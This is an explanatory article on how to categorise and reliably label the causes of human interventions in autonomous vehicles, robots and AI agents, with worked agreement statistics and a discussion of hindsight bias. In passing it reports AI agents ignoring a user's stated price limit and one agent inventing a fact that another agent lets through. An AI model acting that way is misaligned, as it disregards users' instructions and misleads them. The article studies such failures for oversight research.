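California DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies to submit monthly reports of every case in which a test driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must describe the underlying causes using fixed categories: the type of software or hardware issue, the actions of other road users, weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies, and collisions. They must still include a plain-language description. The requirement starts 120 days after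 the rules take effect, so late August 2026 at the earliest.

Fixed categories should make companies easier to compare. But a company now reports a takeover only if it decides that a malfunction made the driver take over, so its judgement about the cause determines which cases enter the data. If a test driver braked for a cyclist only the driver had heard, and nothing had malfunctioned, there would be no entry to label.

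### Starting from the cases

The second route is *open coding*, in which the designer starts without a list and builds the categories from the material. It comes from qualitative social research, and it usually goes like this:

1. Take a first batch of interventions and write a short description of the cause of each, staying close to the evidence ("stopped for dog on lead", "went to wrong gate").
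2. Group similar descriptions, and give each group a name and a definition.
3. Label a new batch with these categories, adding or splitting categories where a case doesn't fit.
4. Repeat until new batches add nothing. Researchers call this *saturation*, a term that Glaser and Strauss introduced in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967).
5. Go back and relabel the early cases with the final list, since some of the categories didn't exist when the designer first read them.
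6. Give the codebook to someone who didn't help to write it, and see whether they can use it.

It is easy to stop too early. Suppose that the causes still missing from the list account for a share $m$ of all interventions. If cases arrive independently, the chance that $n$ new ones in a row include none of those causes is

$$(1 - m)^n.$$

With $m = 0.02$ and $n = 50$, this comes to about 0.36. So if one intervention in fifty has a cause that isn't on the list, a designer whose rule is to stop after 50 cases without a new category still has more than a one in three chance of stopping. This is a serious weakness for a safety log, because the rare causes may well be the dangerous ones.

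Open coding also can't reveal a cause that left no trace in the material. For example, a designer who open-coded silent videos of the delivery robot could reach saturation with a category for speed but none for bells.

CowCorpus, Guo and colleagues' dataset of 20 people and 400 web tasks, avoids part of this problem because its three reasons for intervening come from what participants wrote after the tasks. *Error correction* covers cases where the agent clicks on the wrong thing, acts too early or gets stuck in a loop. *Preference misalignment* covers cases where the agent does something the user didn't want, often because the instructions were incomplete. *Assistive intervention* covers cases where the agent can't handle a website reliably, because of awkward menus or CAPTCHAs, and cases where the user takes over early to prevent a mistake.

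The paper doesn't report how often each reason occurred, whether more than one person sorted the responses, or, if so, how well they agreed. Three of its authors did use open coding, but for a different list, the types of task that people chose. So nobody has shown that a second reader of the same responses would arrive at these three reasons or assign the same interventions to them.

The categories overlap, which gives some reason for doubt. If a user asks for shoes under $100 and the agent ignores the limit, Guo and colleagues count this as preference misalignment. But most people would call it an error, because the user stated the limit. Similarly, an agent that keeps failing to open a menu is both stuck in a loop and struggling with a difficult website.

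Users also stopped the agent early when they were repeating a task after an earlier attempt had gone wrong. They could try a task up to three times, but the dataset keeps only one attempt per task. The failure that made a user cautious may therefore be missing from the recording, in which case an outside reviewer would see the user take over from an agent that was doing fine.

A study from Coventry University combined the two routes. In *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) studied when a remote operator might have to help a self-driving shuttle bus at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham. They collected scenarios from group interviews rather than logged interventions. In two sessions of about an hour, 13 people who worked at the site, including bus drivers and traffic marshals, described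 difficult situations and marked them on maps, which gave 105 scenarios.

The interviewers had prepared questions about animals and objects, other traffic, weather and road conditions, and anything else that might be hard for the bus. Three of the four final types (animals, objects and traffic participants) closely match those questions. The fourth, "local control", came from the participants, and a designer working from a diagram of the bus might not have thought of it. Staff at the centre often redirect traffic or close roads, and a royal visitor arriving at the nearby airport can suspend all transport.

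Unlike a log, the interviews also let Medojevic and colleagues ask about dangers that don't appear in accident data because experienced staff notice them and prevent accidents. However, the first author did the analysis, the paper reports no agreement score, and the team didn't formally check for saturation. Because the interventions were imagined, the categories describe what would make a situation hard for the bus, which may differ from what would make an operator step in.

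### Design choices and what they do to reliability

Once designers have candidate categories, they must decide how annotators will use them. Some of these decisions make the labels more consistent by discarding information, so high agreement alone isn't evidence of a good codebook.

The first choice is whether to allow one label per case or several. In addition to the four types, Medojevic and colleagues labelled each scenario by the kinds of difficulty it would pose (perception, manoeuvre and decision). A forklift driving the wrong way got all three labels, since the bus would have to detect it, get around it and decide which lane to use. Of the 105 scenarios, 87 (83%) got two or three labels. If only one had been allowed, annotators would have had to choose which label to keep for each of these, and they wouldn't all have chosen the same one.

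Allowing several labels means more decisions, though. Suppose two annotators make a separate yes-or-no decision for each category and agree on each decision 90% of the time, independently. With three categories, they will choose exactly the same set in $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of cases. With six, they will do so in only 53%, even if they are just as careful. It is therefore better to measure agreement on each category as well as on the whole set.

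Overlapping categories are fine if annotators may choose more than one, but if they may choose only one, some cases will have two correct answers. The taxonomy of disengagements has this problem because its categories describe different things. A test driver who takes over because late braking made them uncomfortable could go under "test driver", which describes the human's reason, or "control", which describes the car's fault. The designer would do better to have one column for the driver's reason and another for the fault, because a better definition of "control" would still leave both labels correct.

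The level of detail in a list of causes also affects agreement. Annotators who agree on a fine category must also agree on the coarse category that contains it, so merging categories can raise the percentage of cases on which they agree but never lower it. Scores corrected for chance can still fall. Similarly, in the disengagement study, the language model's match with the students' labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 when it only had to mark causes and effects to 0.75 when it also had to assign the nine categories.

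Coarse labels can be too vague to be useful. "Vehicle's own system" covers 76% of the disengagements in the table, and an engineer couldn't do much with it. The usual solution is to record fine labels and merge them later, because splitting a coarse label requires going back to the recordings.

"Other" and "cannot tell" give the designer of a list different information. "Other" should mean that the annotator knows the cause and it isn't on the list. If it becomes common, the list needs new categories. In CowCorpus, for example, 16% of tasks were assigned to the miscellaneous task type, more than to any other type except looking up information. "Cannot tell" means that the evidence isn't enough to identify the cause. If annotators choose it often, the company needs better recordings or has to ask the overseer. A form with neither option forces annotators to guess, and no one reading the labels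 can tell those guesses from the labels the annotators were sure of.

Tired or cautious annotators can choose "cannot tell" for any difficult case. Agreement on the remaining cases then rises because only the easy ones are left, so anyone who reports agreement should also report how often annotators chose this option.

Annotators use tie-breaking rules when two categories fit. Those following the Who&When guideline, for example, chose the agent with the most serious mistake. Such rules can raise agreement a lot, but they are conventions and don't make labels more accurate. If the rule for the delivery robot were "when in doubt, choose speed", two reviewers of the stop at the kerb would agree on the wrong cause.

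Finally, a codebook should separate symptoms from causes. "Motion planning timed out", one of Apple's descriptions, describes what the software did just before the disengagement, but not why planning took so long. The reason might have been a crowded junction or a slow processor. One annotator might label the timeout as the cause and another the junction, so the codebook has to specify how far back to trace the cause. Zhang and colleagues had a tag for a phrase that is the effect of one thing and the cause of another. California's new list doesn't separate symptoms from causes. It includes "collisions", which could be the cause of a system failure or the result of one.

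For another kind of event, the same California rules include a question narrow enough for the company to answer from the software's records. When a self-driving car brakes hard by itself on a faster road, the company must report the type of object that the system perceived as the trigger, such as another vehicle, or "no recognized object". The answer may not match what was on the road, because the system may have misidentified the object.

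### A codebook for the delivery robot

The codebook below is an invented example. Its labels record only the event or state that set off each stop. Other columns record the robot's errors and whether the stop was necessary.

| Category | Use it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible hazard | Something in the robot's path, or about to enter it, set off the stop, and the robot's observations included it beforehand | A pedestrian steps off the kerb |
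| Robot's motion | The robot's speed, position or steering set off the stop, and would have done so on an empty pavement | The robot drifts towards the road |
| Task error | The robot was moving safely but doing the wrong thing | It turns in at the wrong gate |
| Hidden cue | The overseer acted on something about the surroundings or the task that the robot's observations left out | A customer phones to change the address |
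| Other known cause | The evidence shows a cause that fits none of the above | The overseer's shift ends |
| Cannot tell | The evidence doesn't settle the cause | The video is too dark |

Annotators follow these rules in order:

1. If the overseer said what set off the stop, start from that. Then check whether the robot's observations included it. If they did not, and it concerned the surroundings or the task, choose "hidden cue".
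2. If the overseer said nothing, use only what the recording shows before the stop. If something relevant appears afterwards, ask the overseer about it.
3. Without a statement from the overseer, choose "robot's motion" only if the overseer stopped the robot in most of the logged moments when it was moving in the same way.
4. If two triggers were each enough to set off the stop, record both.
5. If these rules don't lead to a category, choose "cannot tell".

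For the stop at the kerb, the reviewer first works from the log alone. The overseer left no statement, so rule 1 doesn't apply. The video shows nobody in the robot's path before the stop, which rules out "visible hazard". The robot was moving a little faster than usual, so the reviewer considers "robot's motion" and has to apply rule 3. In the earlier figures, the overseer stopped the robot in 15% of its fast approaches to a kerb. That is far from most, so the reviewer rejects "robot's motion" and writes "cannot tell".

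Now suppose someone asks the overseer, who answers, "I heard a bike bell behind it." The robot has a forward camera and no microphone, so the label under rule 1 is "hidden cue". The annotator should also write down what the cue was, because knowing it was a bicycle bell would help an engineer choose a sensor.

Reviewers are most likely to confuse "robot's motion" and "hidden cue". They mostly mistake hidden cues for the robot's motion, because the recording shows the motion but not the cue. In the earlier example, all 38 stops followed a bell, but a reviewer without rule 3 might label the 30 fast ones "robot's motion". With rule 3, all 38 are labelled "cannot tell" until someone asks the overseer. If the overseer remembers half of them, the log will have 19 hidden cues and 19 stops still labelled "cannot tell". Such a log therefore usually undercounts hidden cues, and the count depends on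 how often anyone asks.

"Visible hazard" and "robot's motion" can also be hard to separate, as when the robot drives quickly towards a pedestrian. The condition about an empty pavement is meant for these cases. The label is "visible hazard" if the overseer would have let the robot continue at that speed with nobody in front of it.

Rule 3 can keep a reviewer from recording the correct cause. An overseer might let several fast approaches go by, lose patience and stop the robot on the next one because of its speed. "Robot's motion" would be the correct label for that stop, but a reviewer working from the log would have to write "cannot tell". The threshold of "most" is also arbitrary, and a company that worried more about missing dangerous driving than about wrongly blaming the robot could set it lower.

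## How far annotators agree, and how agreement is measured

Two annotators with the same codebook and recording can still label an intervention differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers have two or more annotators label the same interventions independently. They then calculate *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often the labels match, usually corrected for matches expected by chance.

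Two reviewers can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Low agreement is clearer evidence of a problem with the labels or the codebook.

### Four scores for one table

Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 interventions on the delivery robot, using a codebook invented for this example. The codebook has three categories. "Agent error" means the robot did something wrong. "Precaution" means the robot had done nothing wrong yet, but the overseer saw a risk. "Outside reason" means the stop had nothing to do with the robot's behaviour, as when a shift ends.

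| Annotator 1 (rows), annotator 2 (columns) | Agent error | Precaution | Outside reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 60 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
| Precaution | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Outside reason | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 |

The annotators agree on the cases along the diagonal, 60 + 6 + 6 = 72, so their raw agreement $p_o$ is 0.72. Some of those matches would have happened by luck. The three usual corrections all have the same form,

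$$\text{score} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The corrections differ only in how they estimate $p_e$.

*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is for two annotators. It imagines each of them handing out labels at random while keeping their own totals. Both would then say "agent error" in 0.70 × 0.75 of cases, and so on for the other categories:

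$$p_e = 0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.565$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} = 0.36$$

*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels. Its usual formula is in terms of disagreement, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. Here $D_o$ is the share of pairs of labels for the same intervention that differ, which is 0.28. To get $D_e$, put all 200 labels in one bag (145 for agent error, 35 for precaution and 20 for outside reason), draw two without putting the first back, and work out the chance that they differ:

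$$D_e = 1 - \frac{145 \times 144 + 35 \times 34 + 20 \times 19}{200 \times 199} = 0.436$$

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.28}{0.436} = 0.36$$

Kappa and alpha are almost the same because the two annotators used the categories at similar rates. If one of them had used "precaution" far more often than the other, alpha would usually be lower than kappa. Chance agreement is calculated from each annotator's own label rates for kappa, but from the pooled labels for alpha, so a difference in rates counts as disagreement in alpha.

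*Gwet's AC1*, which Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, uses the average share of each category, $\pi_k$, over the two annotators. With $K$ categories,

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_k \pi_k (1 - \pi_k).$$

The average shares are 0.725, 0.175 and 0.10, so $p_e$ is 0.217 and

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.72 - 0.217}{1 - 0.217} = 0.64.$$

So the same 100 pairs of labels score 0.36 or 0.64, depending on the formula.

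### When one category dominates

The scores differ because "agent error" makes up nearly three quarters of the labels. Kappa discounts the agreement expected if both annotators labelled at random but chose "agent error" this often. They would match more than half the time, so kappa attributes most of the 72% to chance. AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on some cases, that each guess is equally likely to be any category, and that uneven use of the categories indicates few guesses. It therefore attributes much less of the agreement to chance. If the annotators had used all three categories equally often and still agreed on 72 cases, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.58.

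Which assumption is better depends on what annotators do when they don't know the answer. If they choose the most common label, kappa's assumption is more accurate. If two annotators label 100 interventions "agent error" without opening any recordings, their raw agreement and AC1 are both perfect, even though I would call the labels worthless. Kappa and alpha are undefined in this case because both formulas divide zero by zero.

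But kappa can also be low for careful annotators when one cause is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators label 100 interventions. Both choose "agent error" for 90 and "outside reason" for two, and they disagree on the other eight, with each choosing "agent error" for four. They agree on 92% of cases, yet kappa is only 0.29, a result statisticians call the kappa paradox.

No single score avoids both problems, and the table can't be recovered from one score. Researchers should therefore publish the table itself, so that readers can calculate all of these scores.

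### Agreement on each category

The table also shows which categories cause the trouble. For category $k$, let $n_{kk}$ be the number of cases in which both annotators chose it, and $n_{k+}$ and $n_{+k}$ the number of times each of them used it. The agreement on that category is

$$A_k = \frac{2 n_{kk}}{n_{k+} + n_{+k}}.$$

For "precaution", this is 2 × 6 / (20 + 15) = 0.34. When one annotator chooses "precaution", the other does too about a third of the time. The last column below is the kappa for each category against the other two combined.

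| Category | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Precaution | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Outside reason | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

"Agent error" has the highest agreement, but mostly because it is common. The annotators are best at recognising the rarest category, "outside reason". A developer could reasonably use these labels to set aside stops that had nothing to do with the robot. The labels are too unreliable for studying precautions, since annotator 1 labelled 20 stops as precautions and annotator 2 labelled 15, but they agreed on only six.

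Merging categories can raise or lower kappa. If the developer merges "agent error" with "precaution", raw agreement rises to 92% and kappa to 0.56. Merging "agent error" with "outside reason" also raises raw agreement, to 77%, but kappa drops to 0.21 because the merged list keeps only the distinction that annotators find hardest.

### What the thresholds are worth

Researchers often describe a kappa value with a word. The most popular scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), who called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, is stricter and recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

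In the invented table, agreement is "fair" by kappa, "substantial" by AC1 and too low to use by Krippendorff's standard, so researchers could report whichever result sounds best.

Small samples make the bands even less reliable. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that kappa runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.56, which covers "slight", "fair" and "moderate". The thresholds also stay the same whatever the labels are used for. Errors that cancel out are acceptable in a rough monthly count of causes, but not when someone retrieves individual cases to retrain a robot.

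### Agreeing on where to intervene

An intervention log records each button press, so annotators already know where the interventions happened. When annotators read a run in which nobody intervened, they first have to decide whether an intervention was called for, and where. Researchers should score agreement on that decision separately from agreement on the type of intervention.

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, did this for a coding agent. The agent, a version of Claude, took 56 actions to fix a bug in a software library for astronomers. It succeeded in the end, after a long struggle in the middle of the run. Three trained annotators read all 56 actions separately, with the same written instructions, and could flag each action for three types of intervention:

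- *pause*, if the agent should halt because it was about to repeat a failing strategy or do something destructive
- *reflect*, if it should step back and consider alternatives, for example because it kept running the same tests without changing its approach
- *clarify*, if it was confused but carried on as if it were certain, and should say what was unclear before continuing

Annotators had instructions to treat intervention as the exception, but one flagged 53 of the 56 actions as "clarify" on the first pass, apparently thinking the task was to label each action's step type. Modgil discarded that pass, explained the task again and had the annotator start over. This was probably the right decision, and Modgil reports it openly, but it means the published agreement comes from instructions that had failed once and needed extra explanation.

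The final labels still hardly overlapped. The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, covering 23 different actions in total. Of these, 17 were flagged by one annotator, six by two, and none by all three. Krippendorff's alpha for location, which ignores the type of intervention, was 0.047, barely above chance.

The next table shows each pair of annotators. The raw agreement and AC1 are calculated from Modgil's counts.

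| Pair | Actions flagged by each | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 6 | 3 | 85.7% | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 8 and 15 | 3 | 69.6% | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 6 and 15 | 0 | 62.5% | −0.18 | 0.46 |

The best pair agreed on 48 of the 56 actions, but on 45 of those 48 they agreed only that no intervention was needed. The last row is a good argument against using AC1 for this kind of task. Annotators B and C never flagged the same action, yet their AC1 of 0.46 would count as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

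Agreement on the type was also poor. Alpha was 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 for "clarify", and "pause" had no meaningful value because annotator C never used it. The annotators used "clarify" 17 times, each time on a different action, judging by the published figures. Modgil describes the annotators as having different dialects. For the same difficult stretch late in the run, one chose "clarify", another "reflect", and the third a mixture of "pause" and "reflect".

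Modgil's conclusion that annotators disagree on the type even when they flag the same action is slightly too strong. The figures behind it imply that two annotators both chose "reflect" for three of the six actions they both flagged.

The broader conclusion, that there is no single stable answer to when someone should intervene, also rests on limited evidence from one run, three annotators and one author. With so few flags, a single coincidence can change kappa a great deal. If annotators A and B had both flagged two of the same actions instead of three, their kappa would have been 0.19, and if they had shared four, it would have been 0.51.

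Exact matching may also understate how much the annotators agreed. Modgil notes that their flags tended to fall in the same part of the run, roughly actions 29 to 50. If two people both wanted to interrupt the agent because it was stuck in a loop, but one flagged action 35 and the other action 38, they would be scored as disagreeing twice. Counting flags within a few actions of each other as a match might be fairer, but it would also produce more matches by chance.

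For cause labels, the most important limit is that nobody intervened in this run. The annotators judged where somebody should have, which is close to judging whether an intervention was necessary. They didn't have to work out why an overseer had stopped the agent. An annotator who would never have stopped it at action 42 might still recognise why someone else did.

### Agreeing on the type

*Why2Speak* comes closer to testing cause labels because its annotators chose only the type of reason. The interventions are remarks that an AI assistant might add to a group conversation, and a language model wrote the reasons while deciding whether to speak. Two people separately sorted 120 of these reasons into five types, with a "none" option for those that didn't clearly fit any type.

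The two annotators chose the same label for 46 of the 120 items (38.3%), which gives a kappa of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.32). Leaving out the eight items that either annotator had marked "none" raised kappa only to 0.23, so the "none" option was not the main cause of the low agreement.

Most of the common confusions involved data provision, the category for remarks that supply missing information. In 13 cases one annotator chose it and the other chose synthesis or reframing, the category for remarks that pull the discussion together. In nine cases the alternative was concept definition, and in another nine it was factual correction. Those three pairs account for 31 of the 74 disagreements.

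A single message can fit two labels. If a group has settled on the wrong deadline and the assistant says that the deadline is Friday, it has both corrected a fact and supplied information. The codebook would need to include a rule for such cases or let annotators choose both labels. The annotators also had different habits, with one using "synthesis or reframing" 36 times and the other 16 times.

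The paper concludes that people can't apply these five types reliably and that the boundaries between the types are ambiguous. The first conclusion is fair for these two people and these instructions, but the second is harder to establish. GPT-5 had labelled the same items, and each annotator agreed with it (on 66 and 79 items) more often than with the other annotator. If some items were ambiguous and the rest were clear, the two people should have tended to disagree with GPT-5 on the same items. But both matched it on 41 items, close to the 43 or so expected if their disagreements with it were unrelated. That looks more like two people with different habits, or two people making scattered mistakes, than like a shared set of hard cases. A clearer codebook or more practice might therefore help a good deal.

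This task still differs from labelling an intervention log. The annotators were given the model's stated reason and only had to name its type. A reviewer watching a silent video has to infer the reason first, so there is little cause to expect better agreement with the same five types.

### Agreement is higher when everyone knows that something failed

Annotators agree much more closely when they look for the mistake behind a known failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 220 failed runs by AI agents in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Three annotators with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems named the component responsible for each failure and the step where it originated. Alpha for their first, independent labels was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. By Krippendorff's standard, the component labels are reliable enough for tentative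 conclusions, but the step labels fall just short.

The paper doesn't say how many runs these scores are based on. According to the paper, the annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves in the first round, but alpha needs at least two labels for the same run, so more than one person must have labelled some of them. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. The final labels are therefore unanimous, but we can't tell from this how well three other people would agree.

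Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, report even higher figures and state clearly who labelled what. They collected 204 failed runs by agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Two of six trained researchers labelled each run before discussing it, naming the step where the failure began, one of five broad categories (such as misreading the screen or choosing a bad plan) and one of 30 subtypes.

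The pairs of researchers chose the same step in 85.8% of runs, the same broad category in 94.6% and the same subtype in 85.8%. The paper gives no chance-corrected score, but chance can't explain much of this agreement. If each researcher used the labels about as often as they appear in the final data, kappa would be around 0.92 for the categories and 0.85 for the subtypes. Two people would also rarely pick the same step by chance, since most runs had up to 50 steps to choose from.

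These results are for failure attribution, though, where an annotator can work backwards from a known failure, such as a broken spreadsheet, and check each earlier step against it. Someone reviewing a successful stop can't do this, because the intervention prevented the failure.

### What raises the scores

Knowing that a run failed probably helps annotators agree, but it isn't enough. The three experts in the study by In and colleagues also knew that each run had failed, yet more than half of the steps they marked were marked by only one of them. Modgil's annotators, who had no failure to explain, overlapped less, and 74% of the actions they flagged were flagged by only one person.

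The studies with high scores also had a rule for picking out one step. In *CUADebug*, annotators traced the failure backwards to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. Chen and colleagues instead chose the step where failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 6. Under this rule, annotators would label step 6, because the system could still have recovered until then. Without a rule, one sensible annotator could easily choose step 4 and another step 6. Sharing a rule makes them agree, but a team with a different rule would agree just as well on a different step.

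A fuller record can help too. Chen and colleagues gave annotators all of each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. The older Who&When dataset logs only the outputs, and they estimate that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of its failures. When a record leaves out the deciding fact, annotators have to guess, and their guesses may differ.

Training and shared background also affect agreement. The six annotators for *CUADebug* were all members of the research team, and had a briefing on the categories and on the difference between a symptom and the first mistake. Team members often know conventions that the codebook doesn't mention, so outside contractors with the same codebook might agree considerably less. Annotators would also agree more easily on why an overseer intervened if the overseer followed a known, fixed rule.

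Coarse categories raise raw agreement. In *CUADebug*, pairs of annotators chose the same broad category in 193 runs and the same subtype in 175. Annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* likewise agreed more easily on the component than on the step.

Accident investigators have dealt with this problem for longer. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a codebook for the human causes of accidents, originally in military aviation, with 19 categories grouped into four levels, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 studies that had measured the reliability of HFACS. Most reported acceptable agreement, and agreement was higher where coders had more training and where researchers had changed the original framework less. Wiegmann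 and Shappell created HFACS, so readers may also want an independent review.

Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS on air traffic control incidents and found low agreement on both the fine descriptors and the broad categories above them. So a team can't assume that its broad labels are reliable just because they are broad. For example, annotators who disagree about whether a controller's slip or poor supervision caused an incident will choose different broad categories.

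None of these studies changed one condition at a time, so their results can't show how much each condition contributes. Someone could test this by taking a single intervention log and varying the training, the codebook or how much of the recording annotators see.

### Accepting a label that is already there

The labelling software may also explain the high agreement figures in *CUADebug*. It showed annotators a machine-proposed diagnosis, which they could check before entering their own. If both annotators start from the same suggestion, they may agree because of it.

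The effect may not have been large. On the largest group of runs, the automatic diagnoses that Zhang and colleagues tested matched the final human choice of step only 21% to 29% of the time. If the suggestions on the screen were about as accurate, the annotators must have rejected most of them. But a rejected suggestion can still influence what someone chooses instead, and measuring that influence would require a second group of annotators who never saw the suggestions.

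Some projects ask reviewers only whether to accept or reject a label. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 failures in large online applications made up of many small services, where a fault in one service can spread to others. For each failure, one annotator, with help from software, drew a graph of how the fault had spread. Two reviewers then separately accepted or rejected each graph, and a senior author settled their disagreements.

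The reviewers made the same decision on 97.4% of the graphs, but kappa was only 0.59. The published rates are enough to reconstruct the counts:

| Reviewer 1 (rows), reviewer 2 (columns) | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 477 | 7 |
| Reject | 6 | 10 |

Nearly all the agreement comes from graphs that both reviewers accepted. Such a review is meant to find the wrong graphs, but both reviewers rejected only 10 of the 23 graphs that at least one of them rejected.

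Even a high kappa here would be weaker evidence than the same kappa for fresh labels, because a pre-filled label hides disagreement when two labels are both defensible. Suppose the label "robot's motion" is already filled in for the stop at the kerb. Both reviewers see a robot moving a little fast, find the label plausible and accept it. Starting from an empty box, one might have written "robot's motion" and the other "cannot tell". Reviewers also count as agreeing when they both reject a label, even if they would replace it with different ones.

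Lu and colleagues used the same procedure for two more sets of labels, with similar results. Reviewers agreed on 98% of 1,000 labels describing the purpose of an agent's database queries (kappa 0.73), and on 97.2% of 180 labels explaining why an agent's diagnosis had failed (kappa 0.53). These checks take little effort and catch obvious errors. They are evidence that two readers find most of the labels acceptable, but not that two people working alone would have produced the same labels.

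For one task, the study did have people label afresh. Two of its authors separately coded 154 failed diagnoses, allowing several codes per diagnosis, and gave exactly the same set of codes to 144 (93.5%). That is very high agreement for a list of at least ten codes. If decisions about different codes were independent, the two authors must have agreed on each code more than 99% of the time on average.

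But they had written the codebook together, by going through failed diagnoses from the same study until the categories stopped changing. They had presumably already discussed many of the difficult cases, perhaps including some of these 154. A better test would use two people who had seen neither the cases nor the codebook before. A project that can manage only accept-or-reject reviews could approximate this by hiding the pre-filled label for a random 50 or 100 cases and having both reviewers label those from scratch.

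## How knowing the outcome changes the labels

An annotator knows things about an intervention that the overseer couldn't have known when pressing the button. The annotator knows that somebody stepped in, and often what happened next. This knowledge can push every annotator towards the same label, which can raise agreement while making the labels less accurate.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Suppose an overseer lets the delivery robot roll past a parked van, and a child runs out from behind it. A reviewer shows hindsight bias if they would have put the chance of this at one in a hundred beforehand but say one in ten after watching the video. A reviewer shows outcome bias if they still say one in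 a hundred but rate the overseer's decision as worse because the child ran out.

### When the ending is good evidence

Annotators can also use the outcome without bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that if the decision maker knew something that the person judging the decision does not, the outcome can be a clue to what it was. If the person judging knows everything the decision maker knew, the outcome adds nothing to the judgement.

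Reviewers of an intervention log are often in that second position. Suppose the recording of the stop at the kerb runs on for ten seconds and a cyclist comes into view from behind the robot. The reviewer now has good reason to suspect that the overseer knew about the cyclist. To put invented figures on it, say that a hidden cue lies behind 20% of stops that look like this one. When there is a hidden cue, its source comes into view afterwards 60% of the time. When there isn't, something similar turns up by chance 5% of the time. Then

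$$P(\text{hidden cue} \mid \text{cyclist appears}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.75.$$

The cyclist's appearance raises the probability of a hidden cue from 20% to 75%. If nobody had appeared, it would have fallen to about 10%. Both are sound inferences about what caused the stop. Neither shows whether the overseer was right to stop on hearing a bell, because that depends on how often a bell means danger, and one cyclist is little evidence of how often it does.

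### The founding experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read descriptions, each about 150 words long, of events such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, and for three of these groups that sentence was false. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

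In one run of the experiment, students who didn't know how the war had ended gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students who had read about an outcome rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. In another run, the fact that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.28 among students who didn't know the outcome, 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory, and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurka victory. This result matters more for cause labels than the probabilities do, because an annotator who picks a cause is deciding which of the visible facts was relevant.

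In a second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told it. So telling annotators in the codebook to ignore the outcome probably won't help much.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications of this study, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. One of the failed replications, from 2025, concluded that the original was hard to replicate.

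*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average hindsight bias of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of those who know an outcome will rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias separately. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably add five years to his life, but killed 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 to the rating. This may understate the effect, because every student saw both versions of each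 case and many remembered and repeated their first answer.

The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but all seven gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. Four of the eight said they hadn't considered the outcome, but their ratings showed that all four had.

A doctor might know more than a short description contains, so another experiment used gambles with exact odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

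This finding has held up better. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online and again found an effect.

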